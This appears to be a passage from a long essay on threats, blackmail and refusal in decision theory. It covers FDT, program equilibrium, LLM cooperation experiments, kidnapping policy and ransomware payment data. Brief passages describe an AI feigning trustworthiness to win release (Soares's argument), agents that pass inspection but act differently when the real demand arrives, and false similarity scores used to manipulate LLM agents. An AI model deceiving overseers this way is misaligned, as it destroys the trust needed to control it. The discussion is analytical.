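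But the target may not know this history. Suppose a traveller loses 60 by moving aside and 100 in a collision, and can't tell real boulders from imitators. Imitators predict the traveller's policy and stay away from anyone who would stand still. Three real boulders arrive each year, so a traveller who stands still loses 300 a year. A traveller who moves aside also loses 300 if that policy attracts two imitators a year, because the traveller then has to move five times. Standing still is therefore better only if moving would attract more than two imitators for every three real boulders. An ordinary hillside has no imitators, so the traveller should move.

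The table shows which cases count as threats under each test, with the threatener from the letter game for comparison.

| Case | Worse than usual | Worse than the target is owed | Cost | Purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener in the letter game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landlord with other tenants waiting | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tax authority that imprisons | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
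| Seller who refuses £10 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boulder | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent that imitates a boulder | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the change | Yes, before the change | Yes, before the change |
| Bank that would destroy its money | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether "blackmail" is only a verdict

Nesov suspects that no such test will succeed. The essay starts by defining blackmail against a baseline, which it calls the default. In blackmail, the blackmailer's decision leaves the target with two options, both worse for the target than the default and one of them better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the offer is better for the target than the default.

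But by the time the target has to choose, the other agent has already made its demand, so the default is no longer possible. Nesov asks how the target could then distinguish the two situations using only the payoffs. If the default has no special status, leaving someone unharmed looks like doing them a favour, "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car."

Nesov hypothesized that "blackmail" is how it feels when the mind, by some process we don't understand, recommends not cooperating, rather than a simple property of the situation. If so, "Don't give in to blackmail" leaves the difficult part to intuition, since a person would have to sense that refusing was right before calling the demand blackmail. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter suggested, about two-thirds seriously, that calling something blackmail is what it feels like to decide to reject an offer in the Ultimatum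 Game. Nesov found this account satisfactory.

People can get by on such a feeling if it is usually right, but it is less help to someone designing an artificial agent. Armstrong therefore wanted a formal definition to use in designing decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate.

One reply to Nesov defines the default as what the other agent would do if it did not think the target responded to incentives. Suppose someone asks for $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. The demand is blackmail if they would have rescued the child anyway, and a trade if they care nothing for children and would have walked on. This definition makes the default depend on facts about the other agent, and it leads to the response test. Nesov objected that it is unclear what an agent that doesn't respond to incentives would do. It might give everyone $1,000, in which case asking for the money would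 change nothing.

Another commenter thought the difference lay in what the target wants to encourage. Giving in to blackmailers encourages them to spend more effort digging up the target's secrets, so the target would rather they chose someone else. Buying from traders encourages them to spend more effort finding goods the target wants, so it would like them to choose it. This reply concedes part of Nesov's case, because it makes "blackmail" depend on which policy serves the target, but it also gives the target a more definite test than a feeling.

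Later in the discussion, Nesov proposed that a target is being blackmailed when it wishes the situation were not happening and the right response is whatever makes that situation as improbable as possible, even if the target has to accept a loss in the situation it is in. Someone objected that this also describes the blackmailer. A blackmailer with a nuclear bomb commits to an act that would be terrible for both sides so that it is less likely to have to carry it out. Nesov answered that the blackmailer can also decide not to make threats at all, which changes how good the other possible situations are, while the victim can change only how probable they are. The objector asked for a worked example, but the exchange ended without one.

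### Whether a vow to punish threats is itself a threat

The problem in the nuclear example applies more generally to targets that refuse. A policy of refusing threats is itself a threat against threateners by the cost, purpose and response tests. In the letter game, refusing a committed threatener leaves the target 40 worse off than paying would, and the threatener 80 worse off. The target accepts this loss only because it expects its policy to influence threateners.

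Active punishment raises the same problem. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two people with $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she threatens to do so unless Bob pays her $1,000. Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he vows to press it after an attack and is certain to follow through, pressing her button would cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500. The vow protects Bob, but like Alice's threat, it is costly to carry out, works by hurting the other person, and would be pointless if that person could not respond to it.

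The order in which the two sides committed does not show which one is making the threat either. The bank made its vow before any robber arrived, and a target may have adopted its policy of refusing long before it met a particular threatener. If committing first made someone the aggressor, the bank would be threatening the robber.

A moral baseline does separate them, because the robber has no right to the money. It also separates a robber's "give me the money or I will shoot" from a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot." Kiener reports that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms consider both threats coercive, and count this in favour of their view. But the less settled the two sides' rights are, the less clearly a moral baseline separates extortion from deterrence.

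Nesov's initial definition requires both of the target's options to be worse than the default, which suggests a way to distinguish extortion from deterrence that depends less on morality. Suppose the default is that the two sides never deal with each other. Extortion leaves even a target that complies worse off than this default, as when a target gives in to the letter and loses 60. Someone who complies with deterrence loses nothing compared with the default. A threatener that gives in to the target's policy sends no letter and gets 0, and a would-be robber who respects the bank's vow keeps everything he already had.

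This version also gives plausible results for the other cases. Rent is not extortion, because the tenant gets a home in return, and neither is a seller's price, because the buyer who pays it gets an object he values more than the money. Taxes are extortion from people who get less from the state than they pay, but not from those who value its roads, courts and police at more than their tax bill. Some people will find this too generous to the state, and others too harsh.

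Comparing an action with a default is harder when the two sides already depend on each other. One commenter on Nesov's essay observes that when firefighters strike for higher pay, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. The union is making a threat if the default is that the fire service continues on the old terms, but it is bargaining if the default is that nobody has to work for a wage they reject. A robber could also claim that successful robbery is the default. If the bank said it would destroy the money rather than let him take it, he would then end up worse off than the default whether he gave up or went ahead, and the bank would be the extortionist.

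*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests judging a practice instead of an individual demand, by asking whether the practice leaves the average agent better or worse off. Extortion wastes resources and leaves most agents worse off. Retaliation against harmful acts can help keep people cooperative, so most agents benefit from it. The essay applies this test to laws that punish people for not helping in an emergency. Such a law technically extorts help from an egoist who would by default walk past, but it makes the average person safer.

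This criterion explains why people accept fines and prisons but condemn protection rackets. It gives less guidance to an individual target, which may do better by resisting a practice that benefits the average agent, or by giving in to one that harms the average agent. The criterion also requires agents to agree on which acts deserve retaliation. Two agents that disagree could each see their own commitment as deterrence and the other's as bullying, and end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

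## How many agents can arrive at the same refusal

In the letter game, the threatener responded to the policy of a single target. If a threat covers many targets at once, one more refusal may not change whether the threatener goes ahead. In that case, a target that recognizes the threat and refuses it only brings harm on itself.

### A threat against ten targets

Suppose a threatener can spend 200 on software that attacks ten targets together. It demands 60 from each. Every target that refuses loses 100, and punishing it costs the threatener 20. The threatener can't leave anyone out, and it learns every target's policy before it spends the 200. If *k* targets would pay, its profit is

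60*k* − 20(10 − *k*) − 200 = 80*k* − 400.

The threatener therefore needs at least six payers to make a profit. With five it only breaks even, and in that case we can assume it doesn't bother.

| Targets that refuse | Threatener's profit if it goes ahead | Each payer gets | Each refuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | −60 | – |
| 1 | 320 | −60 | −100 |
| 4 | 80 | −60 | −100 |
| 5 | 0, so it stays away | 0 | 0 |
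| 10 | −400, so it stays away | – | 0 |

"All pay" and "all refuse" are both Nash equilibria. If everyone pays, a target that switches to refusing cuts the threatener's profit to 320, but the threat still goes ahead and the target loses 40 more than by paying. If everyone refuses, there is no threat, and a target gains nothing by switching to paying. Any other pattern with at least five refusers is also an equilibrium, but patterns with one to four are not, because each refuser could save 40 by paying.

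Game theorists call a situation like this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. All the targets prefer the outcome in which everyone refuses, but paying is safer for a target that doubts the others. Suppose a target thinks each of the other nine will refuse independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, refusing loses 25 on average and paying loses 30. If it is 0.3, refusing loses 73 and paying loses 54. The target should refuse when the probability is above about 0.44. A legal ban on paying, with a fine of more than 40, would make refusing at least as good as paying whatever the others did.

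The difficulty is that the threatener cannot choose among the targets. If it could skip those that would refuse, it would earn 60*k* − 200 and go ahead with as few as four payers, but no refuser would be harmed, so each target could safely refuse on its own.

### When the targets reason alike

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how shared reasoning could help agents coordinate. Suppose the two suspects are exact copies of each other in identical rooms. If they follow CDT, they both confess and get −5 each, like any other pair of CDT agents. If they follow FDT, each considers what would happen if their common procedure returned "silence" or "confess." Each would get −1 for silence and −5 for confessing, so both stay silent.

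The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same conclusion through reasoning he called superrationality. If players are in the same position and know that they reason in the same way, they will all do the same thing, so each should compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have often treated this reasoning as a philosophical curiosity with little bearing on humans. The paper suggests that it suits artificial agents better, because several of them may run on the same model.

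Ten superrational targets would compare losing 60 each with losing nothing, and refuse. FDT reaches this result through subjunctive dependence, which here links each target's decision to the other targets' decisions as well as to the threatener's prediction. FDT also applies when only *m* of the targets share a decision procedure and the rest will pay regardless. If those *m* targets refuse, the threatener's profit is 80(10 − *m*) − 400 = 400 − 80*m*. A group of five or more should therefore refuse, which also protects the targets outside it. A smaller group should pay, since each member would lose 40 more by refusing and the threat would still go ahead.

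The boundary is less sharp if the outsiders might also refuse. A group of four needs only one of the other six targets to refuse with it. If each of those six has a 10 percent chance of refusing, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will. Each member of the group then loses 53 on average if the group refuses, and almost exactly 60 if it pays. If each outsider's chance is 5 percent, each member loses 74 on average by refusing, so the group should pay.

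Kundu and colleagues also offer a simple model of agents that resemble one another imperfectly. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that each other agent will make the same switch with probability *b* and will otherwise keep its current strategy. A strategy that everyone follows is an equilibrium if, under that assumption, no agent would gain by switching. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0 and superrationality when *b* is 1. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues use, cooperation requires *b* to be above one half.

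If all ten targets are paying, a target that considers refusing needs at least four of the other nine to switch with it, so refusing is worthwhile once *b* is above about 0.35. This threshold is lower than the earlier 0.44 because the others now refuse only if the target does, so it can't pay and hope to benefit from their refusal.

Agents that reason alike can still all give in to a threat. Ten copies of a CDT agent that each expect the others to pay will all pay, and their predictions will be correct. Their shared procedure has to account for the others running it too. Experience may not teach them to do this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes twins who each believe "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates." Both cooperate, so neither sees anything that contradicts the belief. But two agents that believe their choices are independent and always defect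 also see nothing that contradicts their belief.

### Programs that read one another

Agents that follow CDT can also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can inspect how the other will decide. In one method, which the economist Preston McAfee described in 1984, each player submits a computer program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

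Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that each program receives the other's code as input and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of McAfee's program form such an equilibrium, because a suspect who submitted anything else would face a confession and get at best −5 instead of −1. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that players following CDT have a reason to submit such programs, because the code one player submits causally affects what the other's program does.

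McAfee's method is fragile, since one extra blank line in the code is enough to prevent cooperation. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with mathematical proof. A later program of this kind, which Duclaux and colleagues analyse, works as follows:

```
DEFECT_UNLESS_PROOF(opponent):
    search all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that
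        "opponent cooperates when it reads this program"
    if the search succeeds:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

An opponent can't exploit this program as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because the program cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate. It is harder to see what two copies would do, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it might seem that neither could find such a proof.

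The two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true," it can prove S. Let S be "both copies cooperate." If S had a short enough proof, both searches would find it and both copies would cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this from the code. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can then prove S, and both searches succeed.

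The ten targets could use a similar program, which refuses if it can prove that at least four of the other nine refuse, and otherwise pays. By the same reasoning, five or more targets with this program would all refuse, if the proofs are allowed to be long enough. If only four had it and the rest always paid, each of the four could have at most three others refusing with it, so no proof would exist and they would all pay. FDT recommends the same choices to groups of those sizes. The program refuses only when enough others refuse to keep the threatener away, so its owner does no worse than by always paying and avoids the risk that made paying look safer.

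Submitting programs does not guarantee that the targets will escape the threat. Duclaux and colleagues show that every equilibrium of the original game in which players choose definite actions remains an equilibrium when they submit programs instead. If nine targets submit programs that always pay, the tenth can't change the outcome by submitting a better one.

Two programs designed to cooperate can also fail to achieve mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues pair the program above with one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and they use this symmetry to prove that the two must choose opposite actions. Since the first program never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the second cooperates.

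Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids proofs by using simulation. If two programs always simulated each other, they would never finish. Oesterheld's program instead cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, a 5 percent probability makes the chain of simulations run about 20 levels deep on average before one of them cooperates outright. Each level above then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only 5 percent of the time.

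All these methods require the players to see the programs that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues consider what happens if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. For example, a target that lets others see only its answers to test questions might answer "refuse" in every test and pay when the real demand arrives. In that case, the only definite outcomes that remain in equilibrium are those of the original game.

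### Programs written and read by language models

Before language models, practical attempts to analyse an opponent's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random.

Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 87.6 percent of the time. It was still right 84.2 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

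Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs to play against each other. They told each agent either to maximize its score, to do so without deception, or to deceive where that helped. Each match had ten stages, and each stage was a ten-round game. Before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's program from the previous stage. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

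The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. But 90.1 percent of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one, so the agents were mostly adapting between stages instead of writing programs that inspected their opponents during play. In a simulation of evolution based on the scores, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones could each be stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their score displaced both other types. The experiment is not a clean test of program equilibrium, because simple reciprocity could sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without any code-reading.

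Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. One player read the other's strategy, then decided whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Each of nine strategies was paired with every other and with itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the strategies and made the decisions. The strategy of sharing with exactly those who would share in return scored highest. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last.

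The second- and third-placed strategies show how cooperators can fail to cooperate with each other. One shared only with cooperators that did not also share with exploiters, much as a refuser might shun targets whose payments sustain a threatener. The other treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shared. Both were meant to support cooperation, but they took everything from each other, because the first would not share with players who always shared, and the second therefore would not share with the first.

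These rankings depend on which strategies Glass included. Both experiments also tested players in pairs, so they don't show whether five out of ten targets would manage to refuse together.

### Whether real agents reason alike

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, doubts that FDT's reasoning about shared procedures applies much to people. Dai's best guess is that human decisions have very little logical correlation. People don't run a clean decision theory, and their choices are also influenced by their differing attitudes to risk, moral views and guesses about what others intend. The group whose choices depend on a given person's reasoning might then contain little more than copies of that person in other possible worlds. With so few real people in the group, FDT would recommend much the same as CDT, and a person among the ten targets would have no reason to expect four others to follow. Dai thinks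 powerful artificial agents might eventually adopt theories clean enough for them to reason about one another in this way.

DiGiovanni doubts that even a common decision theory would be enough. Two agents may both follow FDT and still differ in how they model a problem, what evidence they notice and how they approximate calculations too long to carry out. Such differences could break the refusal of the group of four in the ten-target example. A member that gives each outsider a 10 percent chance of refusing will favour refusal, while a member that follows the same theory but puts the chance at 5 percent will favour paying.

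Language models provide a partial test, since many agents can run on one model. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two subjects tried to give the same answer to a question such as "name a city." Copies of the same model matched 72 percent of the time on average across 16 models, compared with 31 percent for people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. When subjects were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Similarity clearly helps agents settle on one answer, but ten targets of a threat could all settle on paying instead of refusing.

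The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test because each player is tempted to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot games of this kind. Kundu and colleagues repeated the test with nine models, but told them how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. It reasoned that since both players think alike, both will choose the dominant action, which is how two copies of a CDT agent would reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, where it did so 70 percent of the time, and never cooperated at higher similarities.

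Adding a third player made cooperation much harder. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, only one of the five models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, contributed at high rates, starting at 60 percent similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed nothing, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never contributed more than 42 percent of the time. Any similarity above one half should have been enough for full cooperation in this game, according to Kundu and colleagues' model. The ten targets face an easier problem in one respect, because a target loses nothing by refusing once enough others refuse. In a two-player stag hunt, which is similar in this way, the models mostly cooperated without any information about similarity.

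The models were also bad at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. When the researchers said a score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100 percent. Gemini and Claude were willing to cooperate because of such scores. Someone could use a false score to persuade such an agent that it belongs to a large group of refusers when it is alone.

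Different models don't share a single procedure. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven providers across 38 games. Given the same history in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one model cooperated, another defected, and a third planned to cooperate until the final round and then defect.

### When the agents want different outcomes

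Even agents whose decisions are strongly linked need not be kind to one another. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, gives the example of a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent defects against the rock in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does. The agent cooperates only when the other side's choice depends on the agent's own and cooperating gets the agent more of what it wants.

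Soares argued against the hope that a powerful AI with no interest in human welfare would leave people a share of the universe as part of a bargain. For the bargain to work, people would have to be able to tell whether the AI would keep its promise. An AI that intended to break the promise would have reason to look trustworthy, and if people released it based on a guess, it would gain nothing by keeping the promise.

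The same attitude could divide the ten targets. Suppose it costs 5 to prove to the threatener that one's policy is to refuse. If five targets spend the 5, the threatener stays away from all ten, and the other five spend nothing. A target that knows five others will refuse regardless of what it does will save its money, even if it follows FDT. If all ten share one procedure, they can settle the matter by each spending 5. Otherwise, they all want the threatener to stay away, but each wants to be one of the five that spend nothing.

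DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as the original ten-target game, the agents agree on an outcome they would all like to reach, and each only needs assurance that the others will do their part. Conditional programs suit that game well because each can refuse on the condition that enough others do. In a bargaining problem, such as Chicken or the Ultimatum Game, the agents disagree about which outcome to aim for, even though they would all rather avoid a conflict.

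Similarity helps agents less in a bargaining problem. Two identical drivers in Chicken can at least see that both swerving is better than both going straight. A threatener and its target have different roles and options, so neither can use the rule "do what the other does" to work out how much the target should pay. Evidence about real negotiations is thin, but Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues that found no sign that bargaining through AI agents was more uniform than bargaining between people.

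Conditional programs can create a bargaining problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both programs can read the same random number. One player submits a program that stays silent 60 percent of the time and confesses the other 40 percent, provided that the other player's program always stays silent. Otherwise, it always confesses. If the second player accepts, the first averages −0.6, better than the −1 from mutual silence. The second averages −3.8, much worse than −1 but better than the −5 from mutual confession. A player who sees this program before choosing would therefore do best to accept. But the second player could make the same demand, and if both players submit such programs, both suspects confess.

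## Whether refusal deters: kidnapping, ransomware and laboratory games

The case for refusing assumes that threateners try to foresee which targets will refuse, and leave those targets alone. Kidnappings, ransomware attacks and economics experiments provide some evidence about whether threats become rarer when threateners expect refusal. They don't directly test a decision theory, because a government that rejects a ransom demand may be protecting its reputation, and a hospital that does so may be obeying the law.

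### What happens after kidnappers win concessions

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the American policy to March 1973, when Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers killed both men. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorist kidnappers ever since. Britain has a similar policy, while several other European governments reportedly pay ransoms but deny it.

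In 2012, the US Treasury official David Cohen said kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take American or British hostages, because they knew they would get no ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler tested this kind of claim in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. Their statistical model treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an underlying rate, which can jump at dates the model estimates from the data.

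The model links kidnappers' successes in winning concessions to an increase in kidnappings of 64 to 87 percent between 2001 and 2013, and of 26 to 57 percent between 1978 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. The 87 percent is an increase that the United States and Britain are estimated to have avoided. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) had already found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

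The countries differed less in practice than in their stated policies. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in about 11 percent of American cases and 10 percent of British ones between 2001 and 2013, compared with 24 percent for the ten countries that reportedly pay.

A rise in kidnapping after a ransom also has two possible explanations. The kidnappers may have learned that the target pays, which is the assumption behind the argument for refusal. Or they may have spent the money on weapons and recruits, which would let them kidnap more people whatever ransoms they expect.

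### Why other studies find no deterrence

Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation in the 1970s, finds little evidence that the American policy deters kidnappers. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of British citizens, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, head the list. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

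Kidnappers may not have heard of a government's policy of refusal, or may not believe it, because governments sometimes make concessions secretly. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages released from Lebanon. Kidnappers may also want something that refusal does not deny them, such as publicity, a shield against bombing, or the release of prisoners by another government. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminal gangs that wanted cash and didn't care whether a government or a family paid.

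The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues examine how kidnappings change after concessions, while Jenkins and New America mainly compare totals across nationalities. Those totals depend on how many people of each nationality are within the kidnappers' reach. If 1,000 Americans and 200 French citizens work in a region and kidnappers seize ten of each, the totals are equal but the French face five times the risk. Researchers can't use any of these databases to rule out a pattern like this without knowing how many people were exposed.

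Estimates of change over time have a different weakness, which is that concessions and kidnappings may rise together even if neither causes the other. A group that controls safe territory can both hold out for concessions and kidnap more people. Jenkins notes that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to seize than Americans or Britons.

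Secret payments distort both kinds of comparison. When the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis was freed in Syria in 2014 after negotiations by Qatar, everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom, but many people suspected one. If a family pays secretly and a database records a refusal, refusing will look less effective than it is. The known cases are also a selective sample, because, as *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* notes, kidnappings tend to go unreported, especially in war zones.

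Kidnappers may also seize whoever is available and learn their nationality later, so one country's refusal barely changes what they can expect to earn, much as a single refusal failed to protect any of the ten targets. Refusal by every country might still deter them, but comparing countries would not show this.

There is better evidence that threateners adapt to refusal by choosing other victims. In the 1970s, the Argentine government took a hard line with urban guerrillas who kidnapped people for political ends. The guerrillas turned to kidnapping executives of corporations, which paid. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's policy may have protected its officials while making business executives more attractive targets.

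Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers matters more than refusing their demands. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, but kidnapping is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Brazil released prisoners in exchange for hostages and Uruguay refused to, but kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after the authorities suppressed the groups responsible.

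The harm from refusing is easier to see than the benefit. New America found that 81 percent of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups were freed, compared with 25 percent of Americans and 33 percent of Britons. The kidnappers' hostility to the United States and Britain probably explains some of the difference. But a hostage whose government refuses to negotiate has fewer ways to get free, even if the policy protects other people.

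### How many ransomware victims pay

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some do only that. These attacks are much more common than political kidnappings, so there is more evidence about who pays.

Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19 percent of the victims it dealt with paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record. Among victims whose data had been stolen but not encrypted, 15 percent paid. The company's average yearly payment rate fell from 77 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2025. The company warns that its cases are not a representative sample.

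Other sources give similar figures for 2025. The security firm S-RM found that 24 percent of victims paid, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the share at 28 percent, The Record reported. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organizations that had been attacked. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 48 percent paid. These payers made up about 27 percent of all the organizations surveyed.

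The sources differ on the trend. The share of victims who paid rose from 14 percent in 2024 in S-RM's data but fell in Coveware's. In the Sophos surveys, the share of organizations that paid after attackers encrypted their data rose from 26 percent in 2020 to 56 percent in 2024, then fell to 48 percent in 2026. Roughly a quarter of victims now seem to pay, but it is less certain that victims everywhere have become more willing to refuse.

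### Whether refusal has reduced attacks

Even where fewer victims pay, deterrence may not be their reason for refusing. Sophos found that 66 percent of organizations whose data attackers had encrypted used backups to recover it, up from 54 percent a year earlier. A victim with good backups loses less by refusing, so it can refuse without thinking about future attackers.

Victims also have less reason to believe that paying will help. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept stolen data it was paid to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a more recent case involving the software company Klue. After a reported payment to the gang that had stolen its customers' data, a second group turned out to have samples of it too.

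In the letter game, this kind of distrust can justify refusal. Suppose a target that pays 60 still has a 50 percent chance of suffering the harm of 100. It then loses 110 on average by paying and 100 by refusing, so it refuses even if refusing deters nobody. Paying is the worse choice whenever that chance is above 40 percent.

The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 percent in 2025, according to the Chainalysis figures, when it should have fallen if refusal were driving gangs out of business. Refusal may still have some effect, since attacks might have risen even faster if more victims had paid. But a payment rate of about a quarter was not low enough to stop the growth.

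One reason is that attacks are cheap. The Record cites an estimate that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The median payment in Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000. If 19 percent of victims paid that amount, a gang would collect an average of $28,500 per victim. Even if each attack cost $10,000 in total, the gang would profit if more than about 7 percent of victims paid.

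Gangs can also look for victims with more to lose. The average payment Coveware recorded rose by 176 percent that quarter, to about $1.9 million, although the median halved. Much of the increase came from a campaign against prominent law firms, whose clients' secrets would be very damaging if published. As in Argentina, the gangs seem to have responded to refusal partly by changing their targets.

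### What a legal ban changes

A ban on paying works differently from a decision theory that recommends refusal. The ban makes paying more expensive, so an agent that always picks the best available act will refuse if the fine is large enough (more than 40 in the letter game), even if it does not care about its reputation or what the threatener predicted. Because the law is public, threateners can learn about it before they choose a target.

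A ban does not reduce the harm to those who are still attacked. Without a ban, 100 letters would cost their targets 6,000 in payments. If everyone obeyed a ban, 60 letters would cause 6,000 in harm. The ban therefore leaves targets better off overall only if it prevents more than 40 percent of the threats. The first victims bear much of the loss, because attackers may doubt the ban until several victims have refused to pay. Each of those victims loses 40 more than it would have lost by paying, while the benefit goes to others that never receive a letter.

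Refusing to pay a ransom can cost a victim far more than paying. Coveware by Veeam describes two casino companies that were hit by ransomware within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. A hospital that refused could also have to delay treatment.

Britain plans to accept this risk for public services. On 3 December 2026, the government said it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. The ban will be part of a forthcoming National Security Bill, so it is not yet law (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The government had confirmed in July 2025 that it would pursue such a ban (Leiu, 2025, *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector*).

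Many central government departments in Britain already cannot pay ransoms. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* notes that nobody has tested whether a wider ban will make public bodies less attractive targets. Private companies outside critical infrastructure will still be able to pay, so gangs may turn to them. The government has dropped a plan to make victims get a licence before paying. Medium and large organizations will have to report attacks within 72 hours, but they will disclose payments only after making them.

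Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, and Jenkins found little apparent effect. A ban may lead families to negotiate in secret, which weakens the deterrent and makes the data even less reliable. Courts may also hesitate to punish someone for trying to save a relative. If kidnappers expect this, the ban deters them less than the written penalty suggests.

### Threats and punishment in the laboratory

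Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can see every choice and control the payoffs. In *Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) tested their theory of anger and credible threats with 294 participants at Virginia Tech, who played several versions of the theory's share-or-grab game. The first player always gained $10 from a grab if the second player accepted it, and punishing a grab cost the second player between $1 and $5.

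The first player resembles a threatener deciding whether to make a demand, and the second resembles a target that can refuse it but loses something by doing so. Participants played 20 rounds with randomly chosen partners, so they had little chance to build a reputation with any one person. The table gives the results for the basic version of the game when players could not send messages. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how often the second player would have to punish grabbing so that it earned the first player no more than sharing.

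| Cost of punishing | First player shares | Second player punishes a grab | Punishment needed to make grabbing unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 65% | 53% |
| $2 | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| $3 | 35% | 38% | 59% |
| $4 | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| $5 | 8% | 8% | 67% |

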